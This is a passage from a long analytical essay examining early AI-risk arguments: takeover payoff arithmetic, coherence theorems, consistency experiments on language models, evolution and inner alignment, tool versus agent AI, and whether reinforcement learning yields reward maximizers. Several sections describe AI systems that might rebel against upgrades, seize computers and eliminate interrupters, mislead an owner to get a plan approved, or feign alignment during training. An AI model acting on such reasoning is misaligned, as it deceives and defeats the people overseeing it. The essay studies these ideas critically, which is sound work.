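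Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 1 if it takes over, 0 if it tries and fails, and c if it cooperates. If its chance of winning is p, it does better by trying to take over only if p is greater than c. An AI that wants every star in the galaxy might get a thousandth of them by cooperating, so c is 0.001 and it will try even with a 1 in 500 chance of winning. The paperclip AI is already 99% satisfied. If it would lose its paperclips in a failed attempt, it should try only when it is more than 99% sure of winning.

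Shulman therefore suggested that if nobody can make AI reliably safe, people could still build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro similarly thought that agents of roughly matched strength would have a drive towards peace, because fighting wastes resources on both sides. He also proposed a defence in which an agent scrambles its stores of energy so that they can be used only with a key it holds, and destroys the key if someone attacks.

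### What the theorems leave open

The strongest objections to Omohundro's argument concern his theorem. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), argued that consistency doesn't make an agent pursue goals in any ordinary sense. For example, the driver circling between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley maximizes expected utility if the utility function gives 1 to any history in which the agent drives in circles until the tank is empty, and 0 to every other history. By that standard, the driver wastes nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues more generally that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that history above all others.

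Shah is right, and Omohundro's definition of a vulnerability shows why. A vulnerability is a loss that brings no benefit from the system's own perspective, so nobody can identify one without first knowing what the system wants. However, Omohundro included a goal in his definition of an intelligent system and asked what would follow from it, rather than deriving goals from the theorem. Shah's objection therefore refutes the idea that mathematics alone shows AI to be dangerous. It also shows that Omohundro assumed, without arguing for it, that people will build systems that care how the world turns out. I think this assumption is reasonable, because people mostly want AI to get things done, and training that scores results will give low scores to a machine that drives in circles.

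Writers on AI safety had often claimed that an agent is liable to pick a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows this.

An agent that can't rank all its options may be able to avoid sure losses without maximizing utility. Suppose you have job offers in Paris and Rome and no preference between them. The Paris firm adds €100 to its offer. You prefer this to the old Paris offer, but you still have no preference between it and Rome. No utility function fits these preferences, because if Paris and Rome had been equal, the extra €100 would have made you prefer Paris. In principle, somebody could get you to swap the better Paris offer for Rome, and then Rome for the old Paris offer, leaving you €100 worse off. You can prevent this by never accepting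 an offer worse than one you have already given up.

Omohundro said in 2008 that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or else be open to exploitation, so Thornley's objection applies to a position Omohundro held. One reader replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too strict, and that defenders meant only the weaker claim that an agent which avoids a particular way of hurting itself will look consistent in a corresponding way. The drives don't depend on Omohundro's stronger claim, though. A person who can't choose between Paris and Rome still wants to stay alive and have money, because both are useful in either city.

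Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents, even if they prove nothing about where an agent ends up. An agent may reform itself when it notices that it is wasting resources, the people or processes that produce agents may favour consistent ones, and consistent agents may gain an advantage over the rest.

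### Would training weed out the maximizers?

One critic of the paperclip story argued that the people who train AI will select against fanatical systems, much as breeders select dogs for obedience. The critic reasoned that training seldom reaches its global optimum. An AI that starts harming people would also be shut down long before it could defeat humanity, so ruthless strategies work only for a system that can win outright.

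The critic imagined an AI that makes red paint and learns that its next version will make blue paint. If it cares only about red paint, it has to rebel at once, however poor its chances, while a more relaxed system accepts the upgrade and later receives more computing power. The argument depends on AI improving fairly slowly and on taking over the world being hard.

The critic's point about the optimum does not apply to Omohundro or Bostrom, because their arguments don't require training to reach it. The point about selection is stronger, because Omohundro said that the drives appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, and deleting every system that resists an upgrade is a way of counteracting them. Shulman's arithmetic also supports the critic, since the greediest AI will rebel even when its chance of success is 1 in 500, and such a rebellion will nearly always fail in plain view.

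It is hard to know what the survivors have learned, because "never resist" and "never resist unless you would win" lead to identical behaviour for as long as the AI would lose. The critic thought that the rule without the exception was simpler and therefore more likely. That may be true, but we can't confirm it from the training record, just as ten labelled images weren't enough to narrow Yudkowsky's 64 rules down to one.

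### Do more capable models behave more consistently?

Omohundro expected systems to become more consistent as they became more capable. Researchers have recently tested a similar claim in language models, but those models weren't rewriting themselves, so the results don't test his explanation for it.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which models chose between pairs of outcomes. Circular preferences like the driver's were rarer in larger models, and their rate was below 1% in the largest. A single utility function also predicted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeats the comparison with 20 models. On questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and the rate of circular preferences was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But some weak models mostly favour whichever option appears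 in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora and −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The GDPval correlation could easily be due to chance.

Avoiding circular preferences is only a small part of being a maximizer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investments scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for avoiding them. The same models failed a test of whether adding another option left their choice between the original ones unchanged, as it would for a consistent chooser. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a harder test, which varied statements by degree and checked whether a model's preference rose or fell in step. Current models did worse than earlier work had suggested. Reasoning before answering mattered more than size, since the smallest model scored 58.2% with reasoning, while two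 larger models scored 54.1% and 41.3% without it.

A consistent ranking of preferences also doesn't tell us what a model will do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility functions fitted to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper is about a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. This gap matters more to the early arguments than the fit does, because those arguments concern what an agent does to get what it prefers.

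Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied behaviour by looking at mistakes. They asked whether models go wrong the same way each time or differently each time, and split the error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 10, 14, 14 and 18. Its average is 14, so the squared bias is 16. The variance is 8, so the total error is 24. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, here 8/24, or a third. A model that always answered 14 would have an incoherence of 0.

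The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. When the researchers split the answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the rise wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

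Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a simple mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

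This counts against the idea that agents steadily approach perfect maximizing as they become more capable, but the measure is easy to misread. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 2 and 2. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance. An agent with exactly the right goal but random errors in carrying it out would score 1, the maximum. Incoherence in this sense is also different from having circular preferences, so the result doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*.

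Hägele and colleagues gave two reasons to expect incoherence to persist. Very few of the ways a complicated system could behave exactly optimize one fixed objective, and small errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. The first reason applies to perfect optimizers, and Omohundro's drives don't require perfect optimization. The second matters more, because carrying out a takeover would be a long task. But errors can be reduced. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers cut the variance in proportion to the number averaged. An agent can't usually replay its actions in the world, but it could check its plans before acting, and Omohundro's self-improving machine would have a strong reason to learn to do so.

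The models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues thought none of the tasks had a seriously misspecified objective. They worried that when training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve, because greater capability removes other kinds of error but not that one.

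## Did the writers expect a search process to produce agents that share its objective?

Hägele and colleagues worried about training that rewards the wrong thing, but training that rewards exactly the right thing could also produce a system with some other goal. Yudkowsky described a case of this in November 2007, in a series of blog posts about human evolution.

Natural selection is an outer search, because it searches over designs of organisms instead of over actions. Its score is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including copies it helps its relatives pass on. Selection has applied this score since life began, yet humans, the most intelligent organisms it has produced, invented contraception. Yudkowsky's main example is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a search reliably produces agents that pursue its objective.

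### Why people don't pursue fitness

Yudkowsky thought very little of natural selection as a designer. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he calculated how slowly it works. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, in a population of N. Most such genes die out by bad luck while they are rare, and the chance that one spreads to everybody is only about 2s. If it does spread, the average time it takes, in generations, is

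2 ln(N) / s

A gene with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A gene with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

Designs with several interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage only to carriers of gene A, who make up 1% of the population. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Yudkowsky pointed out that a programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor wrote in *Stupidity of Evolution* that evolution can reach only "a very limited area in the design space." A search like this never gets near the fittest possible organism.

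In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky borrowed a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides and applied it to taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. People still like them now that chocolate is cheap, even though this can make them fatter, less successful at dating and so less likely to have children. Yudkowsky compared this to a toaster, which won't redesign itself if somebody tries to cram in a whole loaf, because the intention to make toast was in the designer's head and not in the toaster.

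People can plan, though, and toasters can't, so it is less obvious why people don't plan for fitness. Yudkowsky answered this in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Long before any animal could reason about the distant future, genes were building brains with reward signals for things that usually led to offspring, such as eating fat, having sex and helping siblings. An animal can't foresee that a fatty meal in autumn will help it to mate in spring, but it can learn which prey tastes best. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. To replace all those wants with the single goal of fitness, selection would have had to rebuild the brain's whole system of motives, and supply it with facts that biologists worked out only in the last century. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's "optimization criterion did not successfully quine". (A quine is a program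 that prints its own code.)

Fifty thousand years ago, without contraceptives, a woman who enjoyed sex and loved her children might have raised three of them. A woman who somehow understood genetics and cared only about fitness might also have raised three, so selection would have favoured neither. In a modern city, the first might stop at one child, while the second might have ten and persuade her brothers to donate sperm. Selection couldn't have acted on this difference before modern conditions existed. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, and by Yudkowsky's formula even a strongly favoured gene needs hundreds of generations to spread.

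Little of this was new. An essay in Discover magazine, for example, calls the idea that the brain maximizes fitness "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", citing contraception, the adoption of unrelated children and vows of celibacy.

The example easily passes check (a), since the search stopped well short of its optimum. But Yudkowsky's explanation limits what the example can prove. He blamed the mismatch "above all" on evolution being stupid, and thought another billion years of selection might produce creatures that do maximize fitness. If a weak search caused the mismatch, a stronger search might avoid it.

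The example of the imaginary women shows a cause of mismatched objectives that a better search wouldn't remove. Even the fittest possible design for the ancestral world could want sex and love its children rather than pursue fitness itself, just as an agent that likes red could get a perfect score in the maze with red doors.

Check (b) gives a more mixed result. An animal can act in ways that don't serve its fitness without planning anything, like the bird in Omohundro's example that attacked a car bumper. But inventing contraceptives required planning, and a species that acted only on reflex would still have children at the old rate.

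### Karnofsky's tool

The 2007 posts were about biology. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why anyone should build an AI that acts on what its search finds.

Karnofsky described two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He wrote that in nearly all existing software, programmers can choose either second step. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick anybody into taking that route.

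Karnofsky's proposed tool could search as hard as any agent, and he expected it to be safe because a person would decide what to do with the result.

Yudkowsky replied that a planning program sounds much safer when described in English than in mathematics. A phrase like "describe the consequences of an action to the user" hides most of the difficulty. Any large plan has far more consequences than a person can read, so the program needs a rule for choosing which to mention, and a bad rule could leave out the one that matters. He also thought that building such a program would take much the same insights and team as the work his institute was already planning.

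The risk of deception depends on what the program searches over. Suppose a factory owner wants more paperclips, and the best plan would yield 1,000 but has an ugly side effect. One program searches over messages to the owner and scores each by how many paperclips would result from sending it. If the owner would follow an honest message about the plan 20% of the time and a misleading one 90% of the time, the honest message scores 200 and the misleading one 900, so the program sends the misleading one. Another program searches over plans and scores each as though the owner had already agreed to it. The plan scores 1,000 however the program describes it, so a misleading description wouldn't raise the score. The owner may still overlook the side effect, but the search hasn't selected for hiding it.

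*Tools versus agents* describes a subtler problem. A plan may work better if the same AI oversees it, so a program that ranks plans by how well they work will favour those that keep the owner coming back for advice. An agent would also be much more useful than a tool for complicated projects that involve research and experiments. And a superintelligence may need goals at some stage of its development, in which case its makers would have to be sure they had removed them. Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps leaves out this last problem, which concerns how people would make the tool.

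### Bostrom on powerful search

Bostrom discussed tool AI in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. He accepted that ordinary software poses no threat to humanity, and remarked that no subroutine in Excel secretly wants to take over the world. But he thought this was partly because ordinary software, which often fails to do what its programmers intended, is too weak for those failures to be catastrophic.

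Bostrom also thought that programmers would hand over more and more of the work. They have to know how to do a task to write a traditional program for it, but to build a spam filter that learns, they only need to know how to set up the learning. In the extreme case, they would state a formal criterion of success and leave the AI to search for something that meets it. He concluded that powerful search would probably be used both to develop a superintelligence and to run it, and he described two dangers.

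A search process could be dangerous in two ways. First, it could find a solution that meets its criterion in a way nobody intended. An AI that only answers questions poses the same danger, because its user may follow the plan it suggests. Second, a sophisticated search might plan its own work, including where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computers. The plan most likely to find an answer in time could begin by seizing more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt.

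Neither danger depends on finding the best possible solution. Bostrom's AI would keep searching "until it found a solution that satisfied the success criterion", and he wrote that if molecular smiley faces are the first idea to meet the criterion, we get smiley faces. Suppose that 1,000 plans meet the criterion and 300 of them are disastrous. A search that takes the first one it happens to find has about a 30% chance of disaster, even though it never compares the plans. The argument passes check (a).

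Bostrom wrote that the searches of his day were harmless because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. Such a plan might involve inventing weapons several generations ahead of anyone else's. He didn't think more computing power alone would change this, because the number of possible plans grows too fast. He thought a dangerous search would probably need a model of the world about as rich as a normal adult's. One of his suggestions for a question-answering AI was to limit its search by allowing it a fixed number of computational steps for a single question and then shutting it down.

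In Bostrom's two dangers, the smiley faces meet the search's criterion and the planner that seizes computers is trying to meet it, whereas people neither maximize evolution's criterion nor try to. Chapter 10 therefore comes closer than Yudkowsky's posts to describing a search that succeeds at its objective, although success in that chapter means passing a threshold.

Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* returns to evolution as one of several ways to give an AI values. *Superintelligence 20* (2015), from Grace's reading group on the book, summarizes the hope that because evolution gave humans values that humans approve of, it might not be too hard to breed digital agents with good values. Bostrom objected that the process might find an agent that meets the formal test but not the breeders' expectations. A test that captured everything the breeders wanted would avoid this, but they turned to breeding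 because nobody knows how to write one.

He gave a real example in chapter 10. Biologists bred flour beetles for small populations. The beetles became less fertile and developed more slowly, as a person might have hoped, but they also ate one another more.

### The oscillator that became a radio

In Bostrom's most quoted example, a search for an oscillator (a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate) produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell give a more complicated account of the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002).

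Paul Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and had an evolutionary algorithm choose the settings. A computer set up each candidate as a physical circuit, measured its output, and bred new candidates mostly from the high scorers. He wanted a steady 25,000 hertz without any capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. In early trials he rewarded only oscillation, which almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors. To get the process started, he had to reward any strong output, even noise. The score became

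score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f is the average frequency over 20 samples taken within two thousandths of a second. The lowest and highest of those frequencies are f_min and f_max. If f was 60 hertz or less, only a counted, so that hum from the mains wouldn't pass for oscillation.

A circuit that holds exactly 25,000 hertz scores 25,000k on the frequency part of the formula. A circuit that averages 23,000 hertz but varies between 20,000 and 25,000 scores 0.8 × 23,000k = 18,400k, which is most of that score, even though its signal would be useless as a clock.

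Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency jumped about. They seem to have amplified radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

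Bostrom wrote that the radio amplified its signal "to produce the desired oscillating output", but it did not produce that output. The real oscillators had stronger and steadier output, so they scored higher than the radio on both parts of Layzell's formula. The search found the radio partway to a solution, and a better search would have replaced it with a real oscillator.

This is a very clear case of a search finding an unintended solution without reaching its optimum. Searching harder would have helped here, so the case doesn't support the idea that more optimization always makes matters worse.

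The successful circuits often worked only in the conditions in which they had evolved. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Circuits in earlier experiments used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring and failed without it. Bostrom described such circuits as sensing whether anyone was monitoring the board, which makes them sound more sophisticated than they were.

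None of these circuits searches for anything once it exists, so their surprising behavior passes check (b). Bostrom's argument for danger fails that check, because a circuit that picks up stray radio waves isn't dangerous by itself and his argument requires a system that can also make plans about the wider world.

### From evolution to learned optimization

After 2015, writers on AI safety combined the evolution example with the worry about planning inside a search. In an article for Arbital, a short-lived reference site, Yudkowsky used the name "optimization daemons" for optimizers that appear inside a system because an outer process has optimized it very hard. His example was natural selection, which optimized apes until some of them became general reasoners.

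Hubinger and colleagues, who imagined the maze with red doors, developed this idea into a theory in 2019. They called the inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of getting its goal to match the training objective "inner alignment". They asked what would make training more likely to produce such systems, without claiming that it must. One of their answers was a range of tasks too varied for a fixed set of responses to handle.

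Their worst case was a system that understands the training objective, doesn't share it, and scores well anyway so that training won't change its real goal. This case requires a finished system that can plan, so it fails check (b), but it doesn't require training to reach its optimum. It would make no sense to anyone who assumed that training gives a system the training objective as its goal.

### Is evolution a good model of gradient descent?

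In 2007 Yudkowsky blamed the stupidity of one particular search, but by 2022 he was drawing a stronger lesson from evolution. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he stated something close to a general rule, that outer optimization, even on a very exact and simple score, doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made the best-known objection in a long 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Natural selection instead changes genes, which build a learning system with some reward signals, and each brain then acquires its values over a lifetime. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly 16,000 for every bit, so genes can't specify what a person will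 want. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement as a slow outer level, with a score such as death or reproductive fitness, constraining a fast inner level that learns efficiently but may be misguided.

On this view, training a network is more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution, so critics should compare people's values with the rewards that shaped them. These match much more closely than people's values and evolution's objective do, because people mostly come to value things that have rewarded them, such as food, company and praise.

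Pope also argued that our ancestors could hardly have learned to value genetic fitness when they had no concept of it. Yudkowsky had already written in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century. Language models, by contrast, are trained on data that constantly refers to human values. Developers can also add a new situation to the training data as soon as they think of it, which evolution could not do.

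Much of this is right, and Yudkowsky's own 2007 account supports it. He blamed the mismatch between evolution's objective and the goals of the organisms it produced on a slow search without foresight and on early brains that could pursue only short-term desires. Those limits apply much less to gradient descent on a large network, so evolution is a poor guide to how often training will produce the wrong goal.

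Human evolution is still a counterexample to the claim that a search with a simple objective must produce agents that pursue that objective. A lifetime of learning doesn't make reward itself people's goal either, since most people would turn down an electrode that stimulated their pleasure centres all day.

A man who cared only about genetic fitness would go to great lengths to donate sperm, and hardly any men do. Some critics object that humans are a success by evolution's standard because there are more than eight billion of them, but no population size counts as enough under natural selection. The gap between what people want and what would maximize their fitness may narrow over time, because people whose genes incline them to have more children, or to forget contraceptives, are probably becoming more common.

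Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, also question how much natural selection can tell us about AI, but they are responding to Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. His argument is about competition among AI systems, whereas Yudkowsky's is about the difference between a search process's objective and the goals of the agents it produces.

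Pope's objection also differs from the complaint that the early writers assumed perfect training, because he thinks Yudkowsky underrates training. Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose argued that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a secret plan to rebel, because it could put the circuitry behind the plan to better use. That argument depends on thorough training. If training stops well short of its optimum, a network may keep plenty of circuitry that doesn't help its score, so their own argument fails check (a).

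## Was Bostrom wrong that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers?

Pope criticized Yudkowsky's use of evolution. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who developed his views partly in conversation with Pope, instead criticized a passage by Bostrom that does describe what training produces. In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, which discusses possible ways of giving an AI values, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He thought such systems inherently tended to end up wireheading as they became more intelligent, and concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising.

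Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, called Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers "nonsense". If he is right, Bostrom mistakenly assumed that a learning process passes its own objective on to whatever it trains, which evolution did not do with people.

Ben Goertzel (2015) had already made a broader version of this criticism. In a review article also titled *Superintelligence*, he wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky see intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers" and worry about a powerful one that is rewarded for something foolish, such as tiling the universe with paperclips. Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, thought they had mistaken the dangers of one approach for the dangers of AI in general.

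Goertzel's complaint mostly misdescribes Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The goal of Bostrom's paperclip machine is to make paperclips. A machine whose goal was reward would have no reason to make paperclips once it found a way to set its own reward directly, and Bostrom treated that as a separate kind of failure. Yudkowsky had criticized Hibbard's plan because it relied on reinforcement. The complaint does fit the passage in chapter 12, though, so whether that passage is wrong depends on how reinforcement learning works.

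### Reward as the size of an update

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The basic one, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and PPO, a popular refinement, from 2017.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hall. In the kitchen there is rubbish, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for binning it. In the office there is a button that delivers reward, and pressing it gives 10. One adjustable number, θ, sets the chance P that the robot heads for the kitchen instead of the office:

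P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When the robot goes to the kitchen and earns a reward r, REINFORCE adds this to θ:

α · r · (1 − P)

where α sets the step size, here 1. If θ starts at 0, the robot picks the kitchen half the time. A reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it alone. Reward is a multiplier on the update. The robot needn't have any idea that reward exists.

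Now suppose the robot's chance of choosing the office has fallen to 1 in 1,000. As long as it never goes there, the reward of 10 has no effect on it. If it goes there once and presses the button, the update raises its chance of choosing the office from 0.1% to about 96%, which gives it a strong habit but still no concept of reward.

PPO scales each update to the policy by how much better the outcome was than expected, and limits the size of each update. Reward still affects the policy only through these updates.

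### Reward as something to predict

Other methods estimate future reward and act on the estimate. One standard rule, called temporal-difference learning, updates the estimated value V of a situation s each time the agent moves on to the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γ · V(s′) − V(s))

The number γ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. On its first trip to the kitchen the robot bins some rubbish, and the kitchen's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip the kitchen's value rises to 0.75, and the value of the hall, which leads to the kitchen, rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After many trips the kitchen's value settles at 1 and the hall's at 0.9. The robot chooses between rooms by comparing their values.

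This robot also ignores the office until it has pressed the button. A single press sets the office's value at 5, and the robot prefers the office from then on.

A robot that plans can go wrong sooner, because it uses a model to predict what each action leads to. If the model includes the wire from the button to the reward channel, the robot predicts a reward of 10 from the office and 1 from the kitchen, so it goes to the office without ever having pressed the button.

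Suppose all three robots have become button-pressers, training has ended, and somebody cuts the button's wire in front of them. The REINFORCE robot still goes to the office out of habit. The robot with stored values also goes there, because its stored value for the office is still the higher one. Only the planner acts as if it were pursuing reward, since it predicts that the button is now useless and goes to the kitchen instead.

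The update equations show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a system that seeks reward, but they don't rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a large network trained with policy gradients might learn to plan internally. It might then plan for reward.

### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. He defined a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward.

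Turner thought reinforcement learning would not generally produce reward maximizers. When a robot earns a reward for binning rubbish, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as those for spotting, grabbing and carrying rubbish. It strengthens computations about reward only if they were already active. Some people reply that training selects for high reward, so it must select for agents that want reward. Turner answered that it selects just as strongly for everything else that goes along with high reward, as the maze with red doors also shows.

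Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms end up maximizing reward. Those proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and Turner pointed out that an AI that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. An AI that leaves some actions untried may never learn to seek the reward they would bring, just as people don't become addicted to a drug they have never taken.

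He also argued that a robot that wants the rubbish binned, and understands what the reward button does, has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of binning rubbish. This argument uses Omohundro's point that a system protects its goals to explain why a robot might avoid wireheading.

In the 2024 essay Turner went further, writing that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He guessed that the idea came from vocabulary. Control theorists in the 1950s talked about minimizing cost, reinforcement learning researchers began saying that the point was to maximize reward, and Bostrom repeated it. He added that Bostrom's practical forecast was backwards, since reinforcement learning from human feedback became the best available tool for steering AI, and GPT-4 as we know it depended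 on it.

Turner thought the best argument against his view was that human brains use reinforcement learning and people often do care about something close to reward. He accepted that AIXI maximizes reward in theory, but he considered it a bad use of computing power and no guide to real systems. In 2023 he added a note limiting the earlier essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. The 2024 essay excludes systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training an AI on rich tasks for a very long time until it pursued outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

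### The agent Bostrom described

Turner quoted a short summary, but the chapter also has a fuller passage, in which Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning often involves gradually building an evaluation function. A program learning backgammon, for example, improves its estimates of how useful each board position is. So far as such an agent has a final goal, he thought, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward." He expected any such agent to wirehead if its model of the world became good enough for it to discover that option.

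Bostrom was describing the robot with stored values, and then the planner. He wasn't describing PPO, which appeared three years after his book, or the language models it later helped to train. That only partly excuses him, because REINFORCE, an earlier policy gradient method like PPO, dates from 1992. But his picture was natural at the time, since DeepMind's widely discussed Atari-playing program chose whichever move had the highest estimated future reward.

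One reader of Turner's essay thought Bostrom had in mind a system that keeps learning while it acts and aims for consequences far in the future. People would want these properties in, for example, an AI that defends them against other AIs. The reader added, much as Shah had, that the imperfections of real learning won't make a dangerous AI safe, just as errors missing from our equations won't help a rocket reach the moon.

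The rocket comparison is a fair objection to the view that imperfect training is safe because it is imperfect. Turner instead predicted that training would produce a specific goal other than reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin, and an agent with that goal doesn't wirehead. It might still be dangerous for other reasons, and Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy.

Another reader cited DreamerV3, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, as a sign that the field was moving towards Bostrom's kind of agent. The example is weaker than it looks, because DreamerV3 practises inside the model only during training. When it acts, a trained policy picks its move without looking ahead.

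### The AlphaZero dispute

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned from games against itself, with the result as its only reward. When it plays, it looks ahead. Like Stockfish, it searches possible moves and uses a trained network to judge positions.

The essayist Gwern Branwen complained that Turner's thesis held only if one set aside programs like AlphaZero, as though no advanced AI would plan. Turner replied that AlphaZero wasn't an exception. Its search relies on the network's estimates, and the network may have learned to value things that correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. He would call a system reward-driven if most of its strength came from search that used the reward itself, but AlphaZero's network plays extremely well without search.

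Gwern answered that the search corrects the network. Suppose the network rates a capture at 0.7 and a quiet move at 0.6, but the capture loses by force in six moves and the quiet move wins. A shallow search relies on these estimates and captures. A search that reaches the end of the game replaces them with the true results, 0 and 1, and plays the quiet move. Gwern called the network a cache of precomputed search results. He also pointed out that when such programs are ahead in Go or chess, they give up territory or pieces to make the win safer, because their score counts only whether they win, not by how much.

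Neither side conceded. Someone later posted a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, asking for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms have reward as their optimization target and how common the other algorithms are.

Gwern has the stronger argument about AlphaZero. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's close predecessor, at 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the network with search, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win. By Turner's own test, then, much of the system's strength comes from search, and that search is aimed at winning.

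AlphaZero gives little support to Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers. It searches over board positions, and its reward depends on the final position. Its model doesn't include the machine that delivers the reward, so it has no way to get the reward except by winning. Searching harder makes it better at chess but brings it no closer to wireheading. To wirehead, it would need a model that includes that machine, and its goal would have to be the reward signal rather than the win. AlphaZero is closer to the agent Dewey proposed in 2011, which rates outcomes in the world, than to the agents that Ring and Orseau expected to use a delusion box.

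### What is left of the passage

Turner refutes Bostrom's first claim as a general statement, because reinforcement learning doesn't typically create a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal. Some methods build in a part that picks whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, and the claim is true by design for a planner with a good model of its own reward channel.

Bostrom's claim that a reinforcement learner's final goal stays fixed on future reward is also wrong, although he hedged it. A trained agent may instead have a goal such as red doors or binned rubbish. His claim is the closest the classic texts come to assuming that a trained agent adopts its training objective. It fits poorly with his warning, in the same chapter, that an evolutionary search might find agents that pass its test without sharing the purpose behind it.

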